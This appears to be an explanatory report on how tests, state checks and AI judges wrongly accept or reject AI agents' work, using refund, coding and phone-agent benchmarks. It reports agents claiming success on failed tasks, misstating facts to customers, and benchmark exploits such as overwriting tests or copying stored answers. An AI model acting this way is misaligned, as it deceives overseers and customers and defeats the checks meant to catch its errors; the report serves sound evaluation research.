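# Errors in evaluating AI agents' work and the risk of acting on them

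## What does it mean to accept or reject an agent's work wrongly?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company database. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, prepare reports and change live systems. An automatic test, a second AI model or an employee then checks whether each piece of work is good enough to use. Any of these checks can accept bad work or reject good work. How much harm these errors do depends on the check, on what "good" means for the task, and on how often the agent gets the task right.

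### One refund, from request to decision

Suppose an airline lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that the airline cancelled a flight and asks for $686 back. The agent looks up the reservation, reads the refund policy, works out that the fare qualifies and calls a tool that issues the refund. If the call goes through, a new entry appears in the airline's database. The agent then writes a final message telling the customer that the money is on its way. The record of every step, tool call and message is called the trace. Research papers also call it a trajectory.

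In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent announced a $686 refund to the customer's card when the database held no record of one. The closing message in such a case can be identical to the one that would follow a real refund.

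The evaluator is whatever judges the agent's work. A test runs what the agent produced, usually code, and checks that it behaves as expected. A state check compares the database after the run with the state the task required. An AI judge is a language model that reads the trace or the output and decides whether the work succeeded. A human reviewer makes the same decision, ideally with some knowledge of the job. Most of Advani's traces come from tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks, and its evaluator is a state check. A run scores 1 if the final state matches the specification and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

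The airline still has to decide what to do with the verdict. It may close the ticket on every acceptance and send every rejection to a member of staff, or it may close all the tickets anyway and collect the verdicts for a monthly report. The same mistaken verdict does different amounts of harm under the two arrangements.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

Work is either good or bad, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, which gives four combinations.

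| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work is good | Right acceptance | Wrong rejection (false negative) |
| Work is bad | Wrong acceptance (false positive) | Right rejection |

In the airline's case, wrongly accepting the agent's work means judging that it succeeded when the refund never happened, and wrongly rejecting it means judging that it failed when the refund went through properly.

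Two rates describe how an evaluator behaves: the share of good work it accepts and the share of bad work it accepts. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of AI judges scoring successive versions of agents, combines them in the Youden index, or J, which is the first rate minus the second. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. An evaluator that accepts good and bad work equally often has a J of 0, whether it accepts everything, nothing or every second item.

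J measures how well an evaluator separates good work from bad, but it doesn't show which mistake the evaluator tends to make. An evaluator that accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work has a J of 0.7, and so does one that accepts 75% of good work and 5% of bad work. At an airline, the first would let through four times as many phantom refunds as the second, while the second would send two and a half times as many finished refunds back to staff.

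Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of the agent's work that is good before any check. The base rate has to be measured separately.

### What counts as good work

Measuring any of these quantities requires knowing which work was in fact good, and nobody can observe that directly. Researchers instead score an evaluator against a reference standard, the best available label of success, such as a test suite, a database comparison or an expert's opinion. Li treats test outcomes and database states as reference standards rather than ground truth, with good reason, because such labels can be wrong. In a set of web-agent traces labelled by experts, two experts reviewed the same 84 traces and agreed on 89.3% of them, so at least one expert was wrong about each of the rest.

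Li also looked at coding agents, where the reference standard is whether a software fix passes a project's tests. A separate model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 489 results without seeing the test outcome or the judges' verdicts. Where the tests and all three AI judges agreed, it disputed the test result in about 3% of cases. It disputed the result in 41 of the 175 cases where a fix failed the tests but most of the judges accepted it, and in 86 of the 175 cases where a fix passed but most of the judges rejected it. These disagreements don't prove the tests wrong, since the reviewer is also a language model and, as Li points out, may share the judges' biases. But some of the errors a study attributes to an evaluator are probably errors in the reference standard, such as a flawed test suite or an expert's mistake.

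Errors in the tests used to check an evaluator can greatly distort its measured error rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pieces of work are good, and a test suite fails all the bad work but also 5% of the good work. The tests then label 145 pieces as bad, 45 of which are good. A flawless evaluator would accept those 45, so a study that treated the test results as correct would report that the evaluator wrongly accepts 31% of bad work.

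People also mean different things by "correct", and better labels do not remove this difficulty. The word can mean that the end state is right, for example that the database shows a refund for the right amount on the right card. It can also mean that the agent followed the permitted procedure, such as confirming the customer's identity before moving any money. An agent that skips the identity check but refunds the right person succeeds by the first standard and fails by the second. Cao and colleagues (2026), cited by Advani, call this corrupt success and found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

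An evaluator and a reference standard that define success differently will disagree even when both work as designed. Li found an example on tau-bench. The benchmark's policies forbid an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, but breaking this rule doesn't affect the reward, which depends on the final database state. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 times for one built on GPT-4o. An AI judge built on GPT-6 Sol, instructed to consider whether the agent had followed the policy, rejected 350 of the Claude agent's successful conversations and cited this rule in nearly a third of them. It never cited the rule when it rejected the GPT-4o agent's successes. The GPT-4o agent was 9 points worse than the Claude agent at retail tasks when graded by the database state, but almost 18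 points better when graded by the judge. The judge's rejections of successful conversations all count as errors against the reference standard, but whether they were wrong depends on whether the company cares about the rule.

The most demanding meaning is that the work is fit for use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, floor plans, videos and data analyses, each with the client's brief and the work a paid professional delivered. Three people compare the agent's version with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The team first tried scoring each project against a list of requirements, but gave that up because work could meet the requirements, particularly in design, and still fall short of professional standards.

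One project required a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reports that GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but that the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A reviewer who opened only the picture might well have accepted the work. Employers can set a higher standard still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

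So a base rate, like an error rate, can't be calculated until someone defines "good". In Advani's tau2-bench data, agents reached the right end state in 82% of runs, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those runs a careful supervisor would have approved.

### The same evaluator with a better agent

Suppose the airline has settled on a meaning and has an evaluator that accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. It runs 1,000 tasks with an agent that gets 40% of them right. The evaluator accepts 360 of the 400 good results and 120 of the 600 bad ones, so a quarter of the 480 results it accepts are bad. The airline then switches to an agent that gets 90% right and keeps the same evaluator, which accepts 810 of the 900 good results and 20 of the 100 bad ones.

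| Per 1,000 tasks | 40% of work is good | 90% of work is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good work accepted | 360 | 810 |
| Bad work accepted (wrong acceptances) | 120 | 20 |
| Good work rejected (wrong rejections) | 40 | 90 |
| Bad work rejected | 480 | 80 |
| Share of accepted work that is bad | 25% | 2.4% |
| Share of rejected work that is good | 7.7% | 53% |

If p is the base rate of good work, and the evaluator accepts good work at rate a and bad work at rate b, then the bad share of accepted work is (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b). Both columns use the same a and b and differ only in p.

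With the weaker agent, the main problem is that bad work gets accepted, and rejections are nearly always correct. With the better agent, acceptances are fairly safe, but more than half of the rejected work was fine, so staff who redo all of it waste over half their effort. Accepting all 1,000 of the better agent's results would mean 100 mistakes, while using the evaluator means 110, because it stops 80 bad results but also rejects 90 good ones. Using it may still be well worthwhile if a phantom refund costs much more than a second look, but not otherwise.

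The evaluator also understates the improvement. The share of work it accepts is b + Jp, which here rises from 48% to 83%. The airline sees a gain of 35 points when the true gain is 50, because with a J of 0.7, the accepted share changes by only 0.7 points for each point of change in the base rate.

A jump from 40% to 90% is realistic, since base rates have moved about as far in a little over a year. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested in October 2025, Manus, matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety reported. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and scored 41.3%, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the airline's evaluator had judged these projects, about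 90% of the work it accepted from Manus would have been bad, compared with 24% for Fable 5.2.

A base rate depends on the whole set-up, not only on the model. For the mid-2026 results, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts, so better set-ups account for some of the rise. The choice of model also matters a great deal. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1, the version just before, scores 17.9%, so a routine upgrade could more than double a firm's base rate in an afternoon.

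Base rates also affect the statistics that people quote to show that an evaluation is reliable. The human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly every project. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, without looking at them, would agree about 95% of the time. The 94.4% agreement is therefore little evidence that careful evaluators agree on which work is good. Mazeika and colleagues also expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

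The arithmetic so far assumes that the evaluator's two rates stay the same as the agent improves, but there is decent evidence that they change. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older agents, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had accepted. It then ran the same judge on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and human evaluators accepted 8.33%.

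Those totals imply that the judge's rate of wrong acceptance at least quadrupled, although nobody had changed the judge. On the older agents, it can have accepted at most about 3% of bad work, since it accepted only about 3% of all work. On GPT-5.5, it must have accepted at least 12% of the bad projects, even if it accepted every good one. Li found the same tendency among 35 coding agents, with AI judges accepting failed work more often when it came from more capable agents.

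The right-hand column of the table is therefore optimistic. If the airline's evaluator began to accept 60% of bad work as the agents became more convincing, 6.9% of the work it accepted from the better agent would be bad, nearly three times the share in the table.

### From a wrong verdict to a loss

Regulators require banks to hold capital against operational risk, so they need a definition of it. The standard one comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for bank supervision. Its *OPE10 Definitions and application* (2023) defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. This includes legal risk, such as fines, penalties and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Nothing in the core definition is specific to banking, so it fits an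 airline with a refund agent well enough. A settlement with an unpaid customer would count, but damage to the airline's reputation would not.

An evaluator is a control, which is a step an organisation adds to a process to catch errors. A wrong verdict is a failed control, but it causes a loss only when a person or another system acts on the output. Suppose the agent never issued the refund, but an AI judge accepted the run because of the agent's closing message. The airline has lost nothing so far. Then it closes the ticket, the customer waits for the promised refund, and some weeks later the airline has to handle a complaint, perhaps with a claim for compensation. An error that passes every check and reaches someone who uses the output is called an escaped defect. If a faulty report passes the same checks but nobody ever opens it, the only loss is the cost of producing it.

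Wrong rejections cause losses when people redo work that was already done. Usually they lose time, but with refunds the loss can be worse. If the evaluator rejects a refund that went through, and a member of staff trusts the verdict and issues it again, the airline pays the customer twice.

The timing of the verdict also matters. An evaluator can check a drafted report before anyone relies on it, but when an agent works on a live system, its own tool call may cause the loss. If the refund tool pays out as soon as the agent calls it, a later verdict can at best prompt the airline to try to recover the money. The evaluator can prevent that loss only if the airline holds the payment until the verdict arrives.

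## How do tests and state checks reach the wrong verdict?

Tests and state checks compare an agent's work with criteria a person wrote beforehand. Wrong verdicts usually come from the criteria, which may require more than the instructions did or less than the job needs, and rarely from the comparison itself.

Most of the evidence about tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how it works. The agent gets the text of a report and the project's code from before the fix, and it writes a code change, or patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The tests in the first set failed before the project's developers fixed the problem and passed afterwards, so they ought to show whether the patch fixes it too. The tests in the second set, called regression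 tests, passed both before and after the developers' fix, and they show whether the patch broke something else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

The developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, not to grade agents, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them.

The customer-service benchmark tau-bench uses a state check. Its designers specified what a correct agent would change in the database for each simulated customer, and a program compares the database's actual final state with the expected one. On some tasks, the program also checks the agent's replies for certain words.

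### Four faults in tests

A test can reject correct work when it is stricter than the instructions. In one SWE-bench task, a user asks for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The human fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many valid patches fail because the tests crash at that import. In another task, a web form crashes when somebody submits an enormous year. The bug report asks only for a fix to the crash, but the test also requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already does with other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

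Tests can also lead to the wrong verdict when the instructions leave out something the tests require. In one task, the original human-written change to a mathematics library fixed three bugs in the same function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the bug they read about and fail on the other two. Here it makes more sense to complete the instructions than to loosen the tests.

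Misleading instructions point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. If the agent's job was to follow the instructions, this is also a wrong rejection. A client who wanted what the tests describe would still consider the work bad, but the fault would lie in the request.

Tests that cover too little cause the opposite error, in which incorrect work passes. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, runs each program on random numbers but never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) re-examined programs that had passed and concluded that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

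### How common the faults are

As early as 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem, and published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks in this set were flawed.

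That estimate was too low. In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found material faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the 362 tasks outside the audit. Tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks, requirements were unstated in 18.8%, and the rest of the faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

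*SWE-Bench Pro*'s developers had arranged for a professional engineer to review every problem, clarify the description and remove ambiguous tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* still estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task in its own code repository, running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after making it.

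Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count leaves out any faults the filter missed. The filter may well have missed lax tests in particular, because a test that is too lax produces only passes, with none of the failed attempts that an auditor can study when a test is too strict. The two reviews disagreed most on this fault. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

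Models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must pass broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or 14.4% by the engineers' higher count. Lax tests probably explain part of that. Memorization may explain some of the rest, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks on the older benchmark that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the instructions don't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing such a task is better evidence of what the model saw in training than of how well it follows instructions.

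Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to replace them with two AI judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. The judges read only the instructions and the tests, and decide whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that fails the tests. On clear cases where the right verdict was known, the pair flagged 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Borderline tasks may be harder to judge. The pair flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

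The flagged tasks may have a low pass rate only because they are hard. To test this, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% then passed. Some of those are surely bad, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the same model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks also passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that were wrongly rejected, but the gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the rejected patches were good.

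Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, made the tests harder. They added tests for code that the existing ones never ran, and wrote plausible but wrong patches to see which ones passed. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An added test can itself be too strict, so these figures also need some caution.

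In a benchmark score, accepting bad patches and rejecting good ones partly cancel out. Loosening the strict tests would raise a top submission's score by as much as 12 points, and strengthening the lax ones lowered the best agent's score by nearly 17. A score could be roughly right even though many of the verdicts behind it were wrong. The errors don't cancel out for a company that acts on each verdict, because it ships the bad patches that passed and pays someone to redo the good ones that failed.

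The AI data company Datacurve measured both errors on the same sample. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge assess whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. That gives a J of about 0.68, close to that of the airline's imaginary evaluator. The AI judge may itself be wrong, and Datacurve has an interest in the result because it has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. A plausible reason for the difference, though, is that DeepSWE's tests are hand-written for the purpose and, as Epoch AI describes them, check observable behaviour instead of one particular implementation.

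### What maintainers thought of code that passed

These audits all measure work against the instructions. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who run the projects would use the code. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by agents, covering 95 tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were mixed with 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had adopted years before. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but METR didn't tell them which. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave a reason.

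The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR used this as a baseline and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, compared with 34.9 points before it. The two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the agents' attempts and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or a third after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

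Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and sent back about 15 of the 47, even though their own projects had already adopted all of them. Standards may have changed since then, and the reviewers lacked the automatic tools that usually accompany a review. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptance, so much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches. One maintainer's request for changes is therefore weak evidence that a patch doesn't work, and a single expert's yes or no is a rather poor reference standard.

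In the notation used for the airline, 68% is an estimate of a, the rate at which maintainers accept good work. The study doesn't estimate b, the rate at which they accept bad work, because METR had no comparable set of patches known to be bad. Dividing by 0.68 amounts to assuming that b is zero. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the agent's work was good, not 50%, and METR's figures would overstate the agents' performance. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could easily be 55% or 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

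Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's style. The tests try to check only for the first two, so only those rejections show that the tests wrongly accepted a patch. A patch that works but is badly written should pass the tests, even if maintainers then reject it. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that many of the rejections were for functional errors, and METR's breakdown supports this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4, many more attempts passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

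METR also looked for wrong rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, spread over 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. The gap between this result and OpenAI's 59.4% may partly reflect METR's small, non-random sample, since 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly a fifth. OpenAI also chose tasks that a capable model kept failing, and faulty tests are more common among those. METR's patches came from fairly weak agents, whose failures were mostly real. The 30 best submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied solve most sound tasks, so a larger share of their remaining failures falls on the faulty ones. The same tests may therefore reject good work from a 2026 agent routinely, even if they rarely did so with a 2024 agent.

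METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their patches after reviewers requested changes, and that better prompts might have fixed much of the poor style. The study covers a quarter of the projects in one benchmark and its newest model dates from 2025, so the 24-point gap shouldn't be applied to current agents. METR suspects that other benchmarks would show similar gaps.

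### The right end state by a forbidden route

A state check ignores how the agent reached the end state and most of what it told the customer on the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times each. A judge built on GPT-5 examined the traces for six kinds of violation, including forbidden actions, false statements about policy, and claims of actions the agent never took. It found at least one violation in about 27% of GPT-5's successes and in 78% of Mistral's successes on airline tasks, the source of the 27 to 78% range for corrupt success. On retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi by 68% to 61% on the database check, but lost by 16% to 27% when runs with a violation were disqualified.

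Some of these violations could seriously harm a customer or the company. One agent moved a passenger to the flights the designers had specified, so the database matched, but it had told the passenger that one flight left at 5 p.m. when the system showed 11 p.m. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. The database was unchanged, as the check required, but a colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

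Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and upheld 124 of the flags, so the judge seldom raised a false alarm there. They didn't check the unflagged successes the same way, so the true share of successes with violations could be higher. More importantly, the headline range counts minor violations the same as serious ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for tau2-bench, with at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But one of the common violations, which Li's AI judge also flagged repeatedly, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and few airlines would refuse a correct refund over that.

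### Passing without doing the work

The check is weakest when the right outcome is no change. Zhu and colleagues point out that 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks involve requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The check passes these tasks if the database is unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

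One run that Cao and colleagues describe shows how the same weakness can cause both errors. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The agent rightly refused this and two other requests, but then offered her a new booking, which was allowed. The program playing the customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and the run counted as a success. If the agent had booked the flight, the check would have failed it, because the designers had only thought of refusals. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every end state that a correct agent could reach, which would have dealt with this case.

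Expected states also go out of date. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 13 of the 46 browser problems broke because the websites they relied on had changed. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the resulting wrong rejections lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the browser problems by 28 points.

An agent can also pass a check by tampering with it or by finding the answer. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the same computer as the agent. The password stopped the agent from reading the files but not from listing or overwriting them. An agent could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. In KernelBench, the correct answers remained in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's program could copy them instead of computing them. Agents do exploit such flaws. VentureBeat reported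 that Datacurve's audit had caught Claude Opus using a loophole in a benchmark. Epoch AI deletes the later history of each project before it runs SWE-bench Verified, because that history contains the human fix.

### Independence from the agent's account

Despite these faults, a state check has a great advantage over any method that reads the agent's messages, because the agent's wording can't affect the verdict. Advani chose tau2-bench to study false success for this reason, since its labels come from the database. The state check would have rejected the phantom $686 refund however warm or detailed the agent's closing message was.

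A benchmark's designers know the right end state in advance, but an airline handling a live request usually doesn't, because working out whether the fare qualifies for a refund is part of the agent's job. The airline can still check the agent's closing message against its own records. If the agent reports a refund that was never issued, the run has failed whether or not the fare qualified. But this check would miss a refund issued to a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

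## How often do AI judges accept failed work, and can their error be corrected?

An airline can check its records for a missing refund, but deciding whether the customer was entitled to one requires reading the fare rules and the conversation. Many organisations have an AI judge do this. In recent studies, some judges accepted 6% of failed work and others about two-thirds. A standard formula corrects for such errors, but when a company compares a new agent with the old one, using the formula can make the comparison less accurate.

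### What a judge sees and what it is asked

An AI judge works from fixed instructions. For each run, a program adds the task and some record of the work, sends the text to the model and reads a verdict from the reply. The designer decides what the text includes. Li's judges of customer-service runs received the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and their results. Their instructions defined success as making every change the customer was entitled to and no others, following the policy, and giving correct information. Li's judges of coding agents received only the bug report and the patch, and had no tests and could not run the code. In most designs, the judge gives a short reason and a yes or no, and in some it also states how confident it is.

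AI judges are popular because they need little preparation. A state check requires someone to work out the right end state of every task in advance, whereas a judge needs only the request and the record. Advani measured about four seconds per verdict. A judge can also assess things that no database stores, such as whether a report answers the question.

An AI judge may give a different verdict when it evaluates the same work again. When Li showed three judges 100 patches for a second time, they repeated their earlier verdicts 86 to 91% of the time.

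### False success and the confident closing message

Advani's 9,876 customer-service traces come from agents built on eight model families, and 1,730 of the runs failed. In 616 of the failed runs, or 36%, the agent's closing message claimed the job was done. The share was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Advani suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the customer's ability to check may discourage false claims, because telecom was the only such setting, produced just 15 false successes, and had tasks that differed in other ways.

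These are shares of the failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so false successes make up about 10% of all airline and retail runs. False success accounted for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it acts. It tended to reason that an action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani then tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, each with five sets of instructions. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani combined into a score for how suspicious the run looked. Advani compared the judges by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored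 0.64. Sonnet did no better when given the full task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken.

The closing message seems to be part of the problem. Sonnet scored 0.58 with the message and 0.64 without it. Among runs that had all failed, three of the judges gave suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an admission of failure is a good reason to reject a run. Stronger evidence comes from a small experiment in which Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest closing messages as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 such runs.

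Li found no such effect in a larger experiment with newer judges. For 21 coding agents and 100 bug reports, each judge saw the patch alone, with the agent's final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different bug. Adding the agent's final message changed the acceptance of failed patches by -1.5 to +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The newer models may be harder to sway, or judges may rely less on the agent's description when they can see the finished patch. Hiding the final message is an easy precaution, but a company should test whether it helps with its own judge.

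### A simple classifier as an alternative

Advani also built a much simpler detector, which counts words and pairs of words in a trace and learns from labelled examples which of them predict false success. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data, and it takes about a millisecond per trace.

Advani reports that if each method flags the most suspicious 10% of traces, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is biased against the judge. The reported share of each method's flags that were correct implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test traces but about 45% of the judge's. A judge that flags 10% of its traces can therefore catch at most about 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct.

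AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is a better comparison, but it may still overstate how well the classifier works. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs and hardly any of the false successes, so a program that only recognised telecom conversations and called them safe would score about 0.71 on the whole collection.

The classifier also needs labelled data from the domain where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline traces and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one version to 0.79–0.83 but made another worse. A company that can produce those labels with a state check might do better to run the check on everything. The rewritten closing messages fooled the classifier about as often as they fooled the judges. Half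 of the traces it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, not to give final verdicts.

A further 1,879 traces come from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. All of the runs had failed, but the agent recorded "success" in 75.8% of them. So false success also occurs when there is no customer to reassure. Advani excluded two other agent designs because they never recorded a failure.

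Advani reports an AUROC of 0.54 for the best judge on these traces and 0.95 for the classifier. Both numbers measure how well the method separates failed runs in which the agent claimed success from failed runs in which it admitted failure. Since every run failed, they don't measure how well it distinguishes good work from bad. A perfect judge would have rejected all the runs with equal confidence and scored 0.5. The classifier predicts what the agent claimed, which a company can read in the database.

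### How judges go wrong on phone tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. Two to four people labelled each run, and pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time before resolving their disagreements. The 30 judges, which paired each of six judging methods with each of five models, ranged in accuracy from 76.4% to 90.9%.

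The most accurate judge used one of the simplest methods. Gemini 3 Flash received the task, the agent's actions, up to 48 screenshots and a few general guidelines. It accepted 96% of the good runs and 15% of the bad ones, for a J of 0.81. Two other judges both had a J of 0.58 but made opposite errors. One, built on Qwen2.5-VL, accepted 98% of good runs and 40% of bad ones. The other, built on GPT-5 mini, broke each task into sub-goals and required evidence for every sub-goal. It accepted 64% of good runs and 6% of bad ones.

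Wang and colleagues looked closely at the runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were wrong acceptances, which the team sorted into three kinds:

- **Missed constraint (27 runs).** A user asked for the nearest parking lot. The agent opened one from the search results, and no judge checked whether it was the nearest.
- **Partial completion (27 runs).** The agent typed a note with the right name and text but never saved it.
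- **Surface match (17 runs).** A user asked for the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London on a certain day. The screen showed flights for the right cities and date, but the agent never identified the cheapest.

With GPT-5 mini, 30 of the 48 shared errors were wrong rejections. Many occurred because the judge relied too heavily on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges concluded that the folder didn't exist.

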